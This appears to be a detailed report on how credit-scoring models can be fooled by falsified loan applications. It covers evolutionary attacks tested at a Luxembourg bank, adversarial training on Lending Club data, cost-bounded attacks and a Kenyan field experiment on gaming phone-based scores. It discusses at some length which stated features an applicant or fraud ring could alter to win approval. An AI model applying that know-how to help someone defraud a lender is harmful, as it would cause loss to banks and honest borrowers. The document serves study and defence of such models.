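1. **Selection.** It compares candidates in pairs and keeps the better one, which leaves 20.
2. **Crossover.** It mixes the feature values of surviving pairs to produce 20 new candidates.
3. **Mutation.** It gives each mutable feature of the new candidates a one-in-sixteen chance of a random change, so about one feature changes per candidate.

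The algorithm repeats this for 10,000 generations and returns the candidates in the final group that satisfy the constraints. It allows invalid candidates during the search because combining two of them may produce a valid one.

### What the search found

Ghamizi and colleagues ran CoEvA2 once on each of 4,000 refused requests, then repeated the experiment with parts of the score removed. The table gives the percentage of these requests for which each version reached its goals.

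| Parts of the score used | Valid | Fools the model | Both | Both, and over 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| All except distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| All except amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Constraint violation only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

Oddly, the search in the last row aimed only for valid requests and found none. The researchers attribute this to the random starting versions being far from the valid original, with no distance term to pull the search back. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because they say elsewhere that this version ran for only 1,000 generations.

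Without the amount term, the search found valid requests every time but fooled the model less often overall. It found requests that were valid and fooled the model from 18.79% of the starting points, slightly more than the full version's 17.2%, but all were for less than 1,000 units. A thief content with small sums would have had more than twice as many vulnerable requests to choose from as under the headline figure of 8.45%. That figure depends on the researchers' threshold for relevance, and an organised group could well prefer many small overdrafts to a few large ones.

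The study also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but they came from only about 340 starting requests. That is close to 40 per request, the size of the whole final group. Many are probably near-copies of one another, so the number of vulnerable starting requests is a better measure of the problem.

Where the search succeeded, it satisfied the constraints within about 100 generations, and within about 200 it had pushed the overdraft close to the largest amount the system would authorise. The average distance settled around 0.9. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, this equals moving one feature across nine-tenths of its range, or all 16 mutable features by 0.22 each. These are large changes, and some may describe a customer who really is a better risk. The method assumes that a request that deserved refusal still does after the changes, which is fair when the customer is lying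 but not when a change, such as a new income, is real.

### Retraining against the attack

The researchers then tried adversarial training. They added 4,000 of the successful requests to the training data with the correct label, "refuse", and retrained the forest. When they ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 new starting requests, it found no valid adversarial examples, so the true success rate of this attack, run in this way, is very likely below 0.1%.

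However, the test used the same attack algorithm with the same settings. Since the successful searches all pushed the overdraft close to its maximum, the retrained forest may have learned little more than to reject very large requests from accounts like these. An attacker who asked for 2,000 units might still have got through. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing a defended model with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Here, that would mean at least changing the weights in the score. Tests on public loan data can examine whether adversarial training also holds against other kinds of attack.

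Ghamizi and colleagues report no accuracy or AUC for the retrained forest on ordinary requests, so the harm to honest customers is unknown and could be considerable. If retraining led the invented bank to refuse 1% of the applicants it now approves, 1,000 people a year would lose a loan that most of them would have repaid. Some altered requests describe people who are good risks, and labelling those requests "refuse" would push the model towards such refusals.

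### Could a customer do this?

CoEvA2 queries the model for the probability of each of 40 candidates in up to 10,000 generations, which makes up to 400,000 queries for one starting request. BGL's system handled roughly that many requests in 30 months. A customer who attempted ten payments a day would need about 110 years to make that many queries. Storing the scores of the surviving candidates would halve the number of queries, but the attack would still take about 55 years.

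Stopping the search early would help the attacker more. At 200 generations it needs about 8,000 evaluations, which would take a little over two years at ten payments a day. But only about one starting request in twelve leads to a successful attack, and the attacker does not know which.

The search faces other obstacles besides the number of queries. It needs the model's probability to determine whether a change helped, but a customer sees only whether the payment goes through. The attacker also needs to know which features the model uses and what rules connect them. Many of the search's candidates are invalid, so nobody could submit them, and a customer cannot change their salary or contracted debts ten times a day to test the model.

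Other attacks need fewer queries. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only a model's decisions, and reports success rates consistently above 90% with a small number of queries per record. If it worked under a bank's domain constraints, hiding the probabilities would be much weaker protection than CoEvA2's query count suggests. But its success rate might fall under those constraints, as CW2's did in the BGL study, from 80% to zero.

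The more plausible attacker is an employee with access to the model, or a fraud ring that searches offline on a stolen copy. The bank's query records would then show only one ordinary request. Such an attacker also needs little computing power. The researchers' 4,000 searches took about 24 days on roughly six processor cores, or less than nine minutes each.

Staff might not catch that request either. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites the work with the bank as evidence that manual checks by employees could deflect attacks. But in the process described in 2020, employees reviewed requests that the model refused, and a successful adversarial request is one that the model approves. To catch it, the bank would also have to review some approvals. If 50 of the invented bank's 100,000 approvals were fraudulent and it checked a random 1% of all approvals, it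 would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the fraudulent ones.

Ghamizi and colleagues add that a check of the bank's historical data "revealed remarkable results for the last year", but do not explain what the bank found. The sentence may refer to suspicious overdrafts or to the model's performance, so it is not evidence of a real attack.

### Testing in the bank's own hands

The search is impractical for a customer because it relies on things the bank has and a customer lacks: the model, its probabilities, the list of features and thousands of refused requests. CoEvA2 is therefore more useful to the bank as a test than to a customer as an attack. In adversarial testing, the bank attacks its own model with altered versions of test records and measures how often the model still decides correctly. New models at the bank already go through a partly manual validation before release,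 according to *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, a doctoral thesis written with BGL (Simonetto, 2024). That validation would be a natural point to run the test.

At the invented bank, people who know the data would first list the mutable features and the domain constraints. They would then check each constraint against past applications, because one that is too strict makes the model look safer than it is. If the bank wrongly assumes that nobody under 21 earns more than €3,000 a month, the search will discard attacks that a real applicant could carry out. Marking a feature as immutable when applicants can influence it has the same effect.

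The bank would next sample refused applications. At BGL's speed, 4,000 searches would take 24 of the roughly 90 days between retrainings. A sample of 500 would take three days and, if the true success rate were 8.45%, would estimate it to within about 2.4 percentage points. Unlike BGL, the invented bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so it could start with applications whose estimated default probability is well above its 10% threshold, say over 30%, where a refusal is less likely to have been a mistake.

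The bank can also use the successful attacks to find weaknesses in its system. If most of them rely on changing the stated purpose of the loan, the bank could ask for an invoice or remove that feature from the model, and would not need adversarial training. Providing an invoice is some trouble for an honest applicant, but much less than being wrongly refused. If the attacks depend on a particular kind of account, the bank can limit the extra checks to customers who have one.

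BGL's researchers also suggested running the retrained forest alongside the old one while the new one was still in testing. They considered a request that the old model approved and the new one refused likely to be adversarial. Whether it is depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the invented bank's old model approves 1,000 loans a year that the new one would refuse, including all 50 fraudulent ones. Then 95% of the flagged applicants are honest. Staff could review all 1,000 applications in about 170 hours, at ten minutes each, so sending them to a loan officer is practical. Refusing them automatically would hurt 19 honest people for every fraudster.

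### MoEvA2 and later attacks

CoEvA2's weights suited one bank and one kind of loan. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) replaced CoEvA2 with MoEvA2, which needs no weights. MoEvA2 drops the overdraft amount as an aim and treats the other three separately: fooling the model, staying close to the original application and satisfying the constraints. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all three aims and better on at least one. The algorithm keeps the unbeaten candidates first and fills the remaining places with a varied selection of the next best.

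MoEvA2 also starts from exact copies of the original request, not random versions. Because the original is a real request, it satisfies every constraint, which makes it easier to find valid variations nearby. The user only has to write down the constraints, and the software converts each one into a measure of how badly a candidate breaks it.

The researchers tested MoEvA2 on four datasets, including Lending Club loans with 47 features, 19 of them immutable. One of the ten constraints between features links the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term T in months:

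I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

The invented bank's €10,000 loan, at 8% annual interest, has a monthly instalment of about €244 over 48 months and €203 over 60. An attacker who lengthens the term therefore has to change the instalment too.

MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations instead of 10,000 and found valid adversarial versions of 41.51% of the loans against a random forest and 97.48% against a neural network. These rates are not directly comparable with the 8.45% at BGL, because the data differ and MoEvA2 did not have to obtain a minimum sum, but they show that a model's type can matter as much as its training data. The smaller number of generations also makes CoEvA2's query count less reassuring, although MoEvA2 still needs the model's probabilities.

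Retraining the models on MoEvA2's examples cut the attack's success rate to 3.90% against the forest, but only to 85.20% against the neural network. These tests were harder than the one at BGL because the attacker could make changes four times as large as those in the retraining examples.

The same researchers tried adding artificial constraints. They took pairs of important mutable features and created a new feature that records whether exactly one of the two is above its average. An attacker who moves either feature across its average must then update the new feature too. This reduced MoEvA2's success against the forest to 19.73%, and to 0.77% when combined with retraining. The protection may not last, because the new feature is easy to calculate. An attack that recalculates all dependent features after every change would automatically satisfy the extra rule. So would a customer filling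 in a form, because the bank's own software would calculate the new feature.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy built such a repair step into CAA, an attack they published in 2024. CAA first runs a fast method that follows the model's gradient and corrects dependent features as it goes, then uses MoEvA2 on the cases where this fails. It was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone. The fast stage needs access to the internals of a neural network, so CAA suits a bank testing its own model better than it suits an outsider. The group also maintains *TabularBench* (2024), a public ranking of how well models, including credit-scoring models, withstand attack, with more than 200 evaluations.

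MoEvA2 remains a standard point of comparison. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art among search-based attacks that respect domain constraints. *CaFA* (2025) learns the constraints from example records and reports more successful attacks that satisfy them, with less effort from the attacker. An attacker with enough real applications may therefore not need anyone at the bank to explain the rules. A bank could use the same technique to find constraints that its staff forgot to write down.

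### Back at the same bank

In his thesis, Simonetto applied CAA to 1,093,587 labelled records from BGL. He describes the task only as sorting records into "accepted" and "rejected", so it may not be the same task as in the 2020 overdraft system. He tested five types of neural network rather than the bank's random forest. The table shows the share of records labelled "rejected" that each network classified correctly before and after the attack altered them.

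| Network | Ordinary training: before attack | Ordinary training: after attack | Adversarial training: before attack | Adversarial training: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3% | 43.3% | 75.8% | 75.5% |
| STG | 73.4% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| TabNet | 78.3% | 26.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| TabTransformer | 23.6% | 19.2% | 13.6% | 10.5% |
| VIME | 73.9% | 8.1% | 72.7% | 1.2% |

Adversarial training worked about as well for RLN as it had for the forest in 2020. It barely reduced RLN's ordinary performance, which fell from 0.418 to 0.415 on a measure that weighs errors on both classes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. STG barely needed adversarial training. VIME became easier to fool with it, although adding synthetic records to the training raised VIME's result after the attack to 31.9%. The same combination roughly halved STG's result, to 39.2%.

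TabNet's figures are identical before and after the attack because adversarial training had already made the model accept more than 99% of the records it should have rejected. The attack had almost nothing left to change. A bank that looked only at the difference between the two columns would have ranked TabNet the most robust of the five models.

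## Making a credit model harder to fool: tests on public loan data

Retraining BGL's random forest on examples from the CoEvA2 attack protected it against CoEvA2, but a real attacker might use another method. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, a study from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, used 396,030 Lending Club loans to test whether a model trained on one attack also resists others.

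The researchers trained three types of model to tell defaulted loans from repaid ones: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) adapted to data in tables. Their attacks could change six features: income, debt ratio, credit card balance, share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. A bank would normally get the two card figures from a credit bureau, so most applicants could change them only by paying off their cards.

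### Four attacks and five ways to train

The first attack, FGSM (fast gradient sign method), works out for each changeable feature whether a higher or lower value would make the model more confident of repayment. It then moves all of them by the same amount ε in the helpful direction:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original application, L is the model's error if the correct answer were "repaid", and ∇L is the rate at which that error changes with each feature. The researchers rescaled the numeric features to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 0.1, so each feature changed by a tenth of its range.

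PGD, one of the attacks that failed at BGL, takes 40 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time, but never moves a feature by more than 0.1 in total. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise is added without using the model. It sets a tenth of the numeric values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some loan purposes and postcodes, so it resembles careless data entry more than fraud.

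The attacks cut the AUC of models with ordinary training from about 0.905 to between 0.855 and 0.88. The share of defaulters that the transformer caught fell more sharply, from 75.9% before any attack to 65.6% after FGSM and 50.5% after DeepFool.

The researchers then retrained each model on a mix of 80% original and 20% altered loans, using one attack at a time and then all four combined. The table shows the transformer's AUC.

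| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| On FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| On PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| On DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| On salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| On all four | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

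Training on FGSM protected the model against PGD and vice versa, but the two attacks are so similar that this barely tests protection against unfamiliar ones. In logistic regression, the direction of change that helps the attacker is fixed for each feature, so PGD's 40 steps end where FGSM's single step does. The two attacks gave identical results for that model and nearly identical results for the others. Training on either one gave little or no protection against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on all four attacks was the most balanced option for the transformer and the neural network, and the Twente researchers recommend it when a lender doesn't know what attack to expect.

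On unaltered loans, hardening lowered the AUC by at most 0.006 in any of the three models. Accuracy sometimes rose. For the transformer trained on FGSM, it went from 82.4% to 84.6%, mostly because the model had become more lenient. It approved about 89% of good borrowers instead of 84%, and caught 68% of defaulters instead of 76%. A bank could get much the same result by raising its threshold. The transformer trained on all four attacks stayed close to the original on both rates, so hardening it did very little measured harm to honest applicants.

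### Why a score of 0.98 is a warning

The hardened transformer ranked borrowers far better when defaulters falsified their applications than when they didn't. After training on all four attacks, it caught 75.0% of defaulters with unaltered applications and 95.4% of those who used FGSM. A successful attack should make a model's predictions worse, so something in the altered loans probably helped the model identify defaulters.

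Each model's accuracy on repaid loans is the same to three decimals under no attack, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The researchers apparently altered only the loans that defaulted. That is a sensible way to represent fraud, but it means that every altered loan in the test was a bad one, so a model could do very well by learning to recognise the alteration.

The alteration may have been easy to recognise. The median income in the data is $64,000 a year, but incomes run up to $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range is about $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values before rescaling but do not list their cut-offs. Even if they had capped income at $250,000, FGSM would have added $25,000 to nearly every defaulter's income and nothing to anyone else's.

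The Twente researchers partly acknowledge the problem, writing that the fixed shift makes altered defaulters easier to separate. They regard the smaller gains from DeepFool training as a better sign of real hardening, but DeepFool also changed only the defaulters.

The logistic regression results reveal a second problem. A logistic model's score is a weighted sum, so an attack calculated for that model can only make the altered defaulters look safer to it. Since the repaid loans are unchanged, the AUC cannot go up. Yet the AUC of the logistic model trained on FGSM rose from 0.898 with no attack to 0.947 under FGSM. The researchers must therefore have calculated the attack for another model, presumably the one with ordinary training. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who knows about the hardening, but the hardened models never faced one.

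A fairer experiment would recalculate every attack against the hardened model and vary the size of the changes to the applications. It would also alter some applications from people who went on to repay, because good borrowers exaggerate their incomes too. Without such cases, researchers cannot tell how many applicants who are honest, or who exaggerate but would still repay, a hardened model would refuse because their applications look dishonest.

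### The postcode

An AUC of 0.905 is also suspiciously high for Lending Club data, even without an attack. *LendingClub OOT Default Prediction Report* (2026), from the software vendor K-Dense, gives 0.708 for a model that uses only information available when the loan is made and is tested on later loans. A team project, *Lending Club Loan Default Prediction* (2025), reached 0.80 with a similar restriction on its features. Neither source is strong, but both warn of leakage, in which a feature contains information about the outcome that a lender would not have when deciding.

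The postcode is the most likely leak. The Twente researchers link to a general collection of Lending Club loans, but their data match a file made for a programming course, down to the number of loans and the 9.54% of records with no mortgage count. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, which uses the course file, calls it a "special version" with extra work for students, and warns that they cannot follow the exercise with the original. Lending Club published only the first three digits of a borrower's postcode, but the course file has full street addresses. These are almost certainly invented, because the postcode 05113 appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia.

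A neural network trained on the course file, including its invented postcodes, flagged 6,771 of 79,044 test loans as defaults and was wrong about only 26 of them. It caught 43% of all the defaulters, and no credit model can identify that many this accurately from income and debts. Invented postcodes should not help predict default, but they would produce this pattern if whoever made up the addresses gave certain postcodes only to defaulted loans.

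A short calculation shows that such a leak could account for the whole of the high AUC. Suppose the postcode gives away 43% of the defaulters and also 43% of the borrowers who repaid. A model can then misrank a pair only if the postcode gives away neither borrower, which is true of 0.57 × 0.57, or 32.5%, of pairs. If it ranks those pairs as well as K-Dense's model does, it gets 29.2% of them wrong:

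AUC = 1 − 0.325 × 0.292 ≈ 0.905

The exact match is partly luck, since K-Dense used a different selection of loans, and the 43% for repaid loans is an assumption. But a leak of about this size would make an ordinary credit model look excellent.

The Twente researchers repeated their experiments on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, using the borrower's state in place of the postcode. The clean AUC on this data was between 0.698 and 0.711, which is more believable. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered it by less than 0.01, compared with more than 0.04 on the Lending Club data. This difference also suggests that the Lending Club postcodes carried special information, because the noise swaps postcodes and would otherwise do little harm.

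The Prosper data is therefore probably the better guide to a real lender's exposure, although its test sets are much smaller, at about 3,900 loans. FGSM cut the neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.588, and DeepFool cut it to 0.545, hardly better than chance. On the Lending Club data, each attack cut the same type of network's AUC by less than 0.03. A model that can predict the outcome from the postcode relies less on the applicant's income, so the leak may have hidden how vulnerable the models were.

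Training on FGSM or PGD raised the Prosper network's AUC under those attacks to between 0.81 and 0.83, again well above its score of about 0.70 on unaltered loans. For logistic regression and the transformer, the scores under attack after this training stayed close to those on unaltered loans. So the suspicious pattern doesn't depend on the postcode, though it varies between models.

### Attackers who follow the rules of the data

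The Twente attacks change income and debt ratio separately, so they can produce applications that break domain constraints, as the standard attacks did at BGL. Training a model to reject such applications duplicates a check, because the bank's own software would already catch them.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues test attacks that try to satisfy such constraints, for example that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than she has ever had in total. They define five levels of access, each with and without knowledge of the constraints, which gives ten kinds of attacker. The right-hand column below matches each level to someone who might attack the invented bank.

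| What the attacker has | Possible attacker |
|---|---|
| The model's internals and all its training data | A member of the modelling team |
| Answers to queries and all the training data | An employee with access to loan records and a broker's connection |
| All the training data, but no access to the model | A former analyst who kept a copy of the records |
| Part of the training data | Someone who has obtained one region's loan files |
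| Similar data from elsewhere | A fraud ring with public loan records |

In the last three rows, the attacker trains a substitute model and hopes that an application that fools the substitute will also fool the bank's model. In this setup, the bank's monitoring rejects any application that breaks a constraint.

Constraint-aware attacks restrict the attacker but are a stricter test of a defence, because every success is an application that the bank's consistency checks would let through. One such attack, MoEvA2, still fooled a retrained neural network on 85.20% of Lending Club loans, while the Twente figures suggest almost complete protection. Although the two studies used different measures and set different limits on the attacker, a bank that had run only the Twente tests would be far too confident.

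### What an attack costs and what it earns

All these tests limit the distance between the altered application and the original. That makes sense for photographs, where a large change would be visible, but it ignores how much effort or money each lie on a loan application takes. An applicant can change the purpose of her loan with one click, but she may need a forged payslip to support a false income.

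Kireev and colleagues proposed in 2023 that testers should limit attackers by money instead. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning a real application x into a false one x′, and g(x′) the attacker's gain if the bank approves it. There are two kinds of limit:

- Under a **cost bound**, the attacker can afford any change with c(x, x′) ≤ B, where B is a fixed budget.
- Under a **utility bound**, the attacker makes a change only if it pays, so g(x′) − c(x, x′) must be greater than zero, or greater than some minimum profit.

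Suppose a forged payslip costs €300. Under the cost bound, an applicant with a budget of €250 cannot attack, however large the loan. Under the utility bound, an applicant attacks only if the payslip would gain him more than it costs. If he already qualifies for €10,000 and the payslip would raise that to €10,200, he would spend €300 to gain €200, so he doesn't forge it. If he would otherwise get nothing and the payslip would get him €10,000, he forges it and gains €9,700.

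An applicant who intends to repay gains only the difference between this loan and her next best offer. The invented bank charges 8% for €10,000 over four years. If another lender would charge her 14%, the bank's loan saves her about €1,400 in interest, and the payslip is worth its price. If the other lender would charge 9%, she saves only about €230 and would lose money by cheating.

The forgery may also fail. With a one-in-five chance of success, a €1,000 loan is worth an average of only €200 to a thief, less than the forged payslip costs. A €10,000 loan is worth €2,000, so he would go ahead unless the risk of prosecution deterred him.

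A bank can use either bound in adversarial training by generating only false applications that an attacker could afford or would profit from. The model then learns to resist cheap false claims in applications for large loans, without losing accuracy on honest applicants to resist forgeries that nobody would buy. However, the bank has to guess the price of each forgery. A fraud ring that reuses one template for a hundred payslips pays far less than €300 for each, so a model trained using the €300 estimate may be vulnerable to the ring's applications.

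### Checking what applicants state

A simpler approach is to make lying harder. If the bank confirms a feature with someone other than the applicant, she has to deceive that source as well. The Twente researchers recommend plausibility checks, consistency rules and verification against external sources, especially for the features that influence the model most, but they did not measure how effective these checks would be or how much they would cost.

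Lending Club recorded whether it had verified each borrower's income. The Twente experiments set limits on changes for each feature rather than for each loan, so they apparently allowed a false income even where the company had checked it, and in that respect they overstate the danger.

Checking everyone would be expensive. If the invented bank asked all 200,000 applicants for payslips and staff spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 16,700 hours a year. If 5% of applicants could not produce a payslip, perhaps because they were self-employed or had just started a job, 10,000 people would need other proof or lose the chance of a loan. Everyone else would wait longer for a decision, which now takes seconds.

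The bank can check far fewer people by asking for proof of income only when the stated income decides the outcome. To find these cases, it can rerun each approved application, replacing the stated income with the salary that arrives in the applicant's account or, for someone who banks elsewhere, a low standard figure. If the model still approves the loan, a lie about income could not have changed the decision. Cutting the stated income by a fifth is less safe, because a liar can defeat that test by exaggerating more.

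Suppose 15,000 of the 100,000 approvals fail that test. Staff would need 1,250 hours to check them, and about 750 people would have trouble finding a payslip. The burden would fall mainly on applicants near the threshold and those new to the bank. Forged documents limit how far the bank can trust the result.

### Giving stated features less weight

If checking applicants' statements is impractical, the bank can make the model rely less on them. The applicant with a monthly income of €3,000 has an estimated default probability of 11%, and claiming €3,400 would bring it just under the 10% threshold. If the bank halved the influence of income, including its effect through the debt ratio, and changed nothing else, claiming the extra €400 would lower the probability only to about 10.5%. She would have to claim about €3,800 to get the loan, a bigger lie that is easier to notice.

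This requires no documents and causes no delay, but an applicant who really earns €3,400 would also score 10.5%, and the bank would refuse her. The model would be less accurate for everyone who truthfully reports a good income. Retraining would recover some of this accuracy by giving more weight to bureau records, but that would do little for people with short credit histories. A sensible compromise is to give income full weight only after the bank has verified it, so that an honest applicant can choose between sending a payslip and accepting a more cautious estimate.

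### Forcing the score to move in one direction

A flexible model can learn odd patterns from small groups, such as a lower risk for people who earn €2,900 than for those who earn €3,000. An attacker can exploit this by understating their income, which a loan officer is unlikely to question. In a monotone model, the bank decides in advance which direction each input can move the estimated risk. If everything else is equal, a higher income can never raise the risk and a larger debt can never lower it. For decision trees, the training software can enforce this by rejecting any split that breaks the rule.

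This rule doesn't stop applicants from inflating their incomes. Logistic regression is already monotone in each numeric feature, because each has one fixed weight. In the Twente experiments, FGSM still cut its AUC from 0.904 to 0.862, a slightly larger drop than for the other two models.

A monotone model does make testing easier. The most favourable lie always combines the highest believable income with the lowest believable debt, so the bank can calculate the worst case directly. It would need to score 24 versions of an application, one for each combination of 12 loan purposes and two loan terms, while CoEvA2 might need 400,000. The bank also knows to look for overstated income and understated debt. Honest applicants get some protection too, because truthfully reporting a pay rise can never count against them.

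Requiring that predicted risk never fall as debt rises makes the model less accurate where actual risk does fall. Suppose that 7% of people with no debts default, because many of them have never borrowed, while 4% of people with small debts do. If the two groups are the same size, the best the model can do under this rule is to predict 5.5% for both. A borrower with small debts whose other features double her risk would then score 11% instead of 8%, and the bank would refuse her. The bank could avoid this by applying the rule only above a certain level of debt, but then an applicant with no debts could improve her score by declaring a fictitious small loan, unless the bank checked with the credit bureau.

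## Applicants who change their behaviour: a field experiment in Kenya

In the tests on public loan data, software altered the applications, so the researchers had to assume what a real applicant could change and how hard that would be. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured both among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They paid participants according to how an algorithm classified their phone use, and told some of them how the algorithm worked.

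Digital lenders in Kenya use the same kind of data. Their apps record how a customer calls, texts and uses the phone, and a model turns the record into a lending decision. Around the time of the experiment, which ran in 2019 and early 2020, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. A typical loan was about $5.

The paper cites a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out how its algorithm made decisions, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The surveys of AI practitioners found no attack on a lender's credit model, so this press report is probably the best candidate for a real case. It combines model theft with adversarial applications, because the fraudster had to learn the model from its decisions before he could fool it.

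### Paying people to use their phones differently

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards. Their app recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of texts sent and the battery level. Participants received about 100 shillings a week (roughly $1) for uploading their data, and could earn up to 1,000 shillings from a weekly challenge.

In some weeks participants received a flat sum however they used their phones, which showed the researchers how participants normally behaved. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. In the final stage it offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone the algorithm placed in a particular category, such as high earners or intelligent people.

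For that stage the researchers built two scoring rules for each target. The standard rule was a LASSO regression fitted to people's normal behaviour. The robust rule allowed for how people would respond to it. They assigned the rules at random and also randomised whether participants could see them. Some participants learned only the target and the maximum reward, while others got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders.

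### What it costs to change a habit

To build the robust rule, the researchers had to know how hard each behaviour is to change. They assumed that the cost rises with the square of the change. If a person changes a behaviour by d, it costs her ½cd², where c is a number estimated for that behaviour. If the rule pays w for each unit, she gains wd, and her best choice is

d = w / c.

The weeks with a price on one behaviour provided the estimates of c. The other columns in this table follow from the two formulas.

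| Behaviour | c | Extra per week if each earns one cent | Cost to the person of ten extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 | 2 cents |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 | 24 cents |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 | 56 cents |
| Different person who texts her | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

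These differences between people cause most of the loss in accuracy. If everyone added 29 texts, a lender could subtract 29 from every count and rank applicants as accurately as before. But when some add 40 and others 15, the count reflects both whatever it predicted before and how well each applicant can game it.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the invented bank introduces a small overdraft and sets each customer's limit from two features, monthly deposits and the length of the customer's unbroken salary record. It measures both in standard deviations, so one unit is a typical difference between customers. In past data, the right limit rose by €50 for each unit of deposits and €40 for each unit of salary record. The two features have a correlation of 0.5.

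Deposits are easy to inflate because a customer with an account elsewhere can send the same €500 back and forth. Suppose half the customers have such an account and are otherwise like the rest. If the bank puts a weight of w₁ euros on deposits, those customers raise their deposits by w₁/30 units. Nobody can fake the salary record, which has weight w₂.

With the original weights, the gamers raise their deposits by 1.67 units and their limits by €83. The bank can lower every limit by the average increase, €42, but then it lends half its customers €42 too much and the other half €42 too little. The average squared error is

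(50 − w₁)² + (40 − w₂)² + (50 − w₁)(40 − w₂) + (w₁²/60)².

The first three terms are the error added by moving away from the weights that best fit honest behaviour, and the last is the error caused by gaming. The total is smallest when w₁ is 30 and w₂ is 50, so the salary record becomes the more important feature. The table gives the square root of the average squared error, assuming the bank sets the average limit correctly each time.

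| Rule | Weight on deposits | Weight on salary record | Typical error if nobody games | Typical error if half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | €50 | €40 | €0 | €42 |
| Leave out deposits | €0 | €65 | €43 | €43 |
| Allow for gaming | €30 | €50 | €17 | €23 |

Leaving out deposits, the vulnerable feature, is no better here than ignoring the problem, because deposits still contain useful information. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, Björkegren and colleagues also found that their method did better than excluding the behaviours easiest to change.

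The robust rule sets some honest customers' limits too low. A customer with deposits one unit above average and an average salary record deserves a limit €50 above average. If she does not game the rule, it adds €30 for her deposits and subtracts €15 to offset other people's gaming, so her limit is only €15 above average.

### What happened in Nairobi

For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each call made but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It dropped texts received and used evening texts, which were harder to change.

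The researchers compared each participant's earnings with what they would have wanted to pay her, given her actual income or other characteristic. The table shows the typical error across all targets.

| Rule | Hidden from participants | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When both rules were published, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). A lender that replaced a hidden standard rule with a published robust one would see its error rise by 9.3%. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was smaller and could easily be due to chance, as there were only 90 observations of one published rule and 74 of the other.

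The pooled result probably overstates the robust rule's usual advantage. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they preferred targets for which the two rules differed clearly, and that these are likely to be more sensitive to gaming.

The algorithms also predicted poorly even without gaming. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the best rule would have reduced the typical error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the same. If the other targets were as hard to predict, both published rules did worse than equal payments. The experiment is therefore better evidence on how the rules compare than on whether a lender should use phone data.

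The cost model worked well for the robust rules but overestimated the danger to the standard ones. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. The researchers suggest that precise cost estimates may not be essential, provided the method avoids rules that are easy to game.

A bank could get rough estimates of what it costs applicants to change their behaviour more cheaply by asking people. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments, and the correlation with the measured costs was only 0.30. Still, in simulation, a rule built on these guesses did substantially better than the standard rule at predicting income and about as well at predicting intelligence. A bank could use similar estimates to set the costs in cost-bounded adversarial training.

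### Why ordinary retraining is a poor substitute

The invented bank's quarterly retraining may not correct for gaming. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with three features, in a case chosen to show large effects. The standard rule's squared error was 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Retraining moved the weight to other features, people changed those, and the next round moved it back. The error swung between roughly 4,200 and 1,490 in the early rounds, while the robust rule's error was 6.9.

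Retraining did better in simulations based on the Kenyan data. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining.

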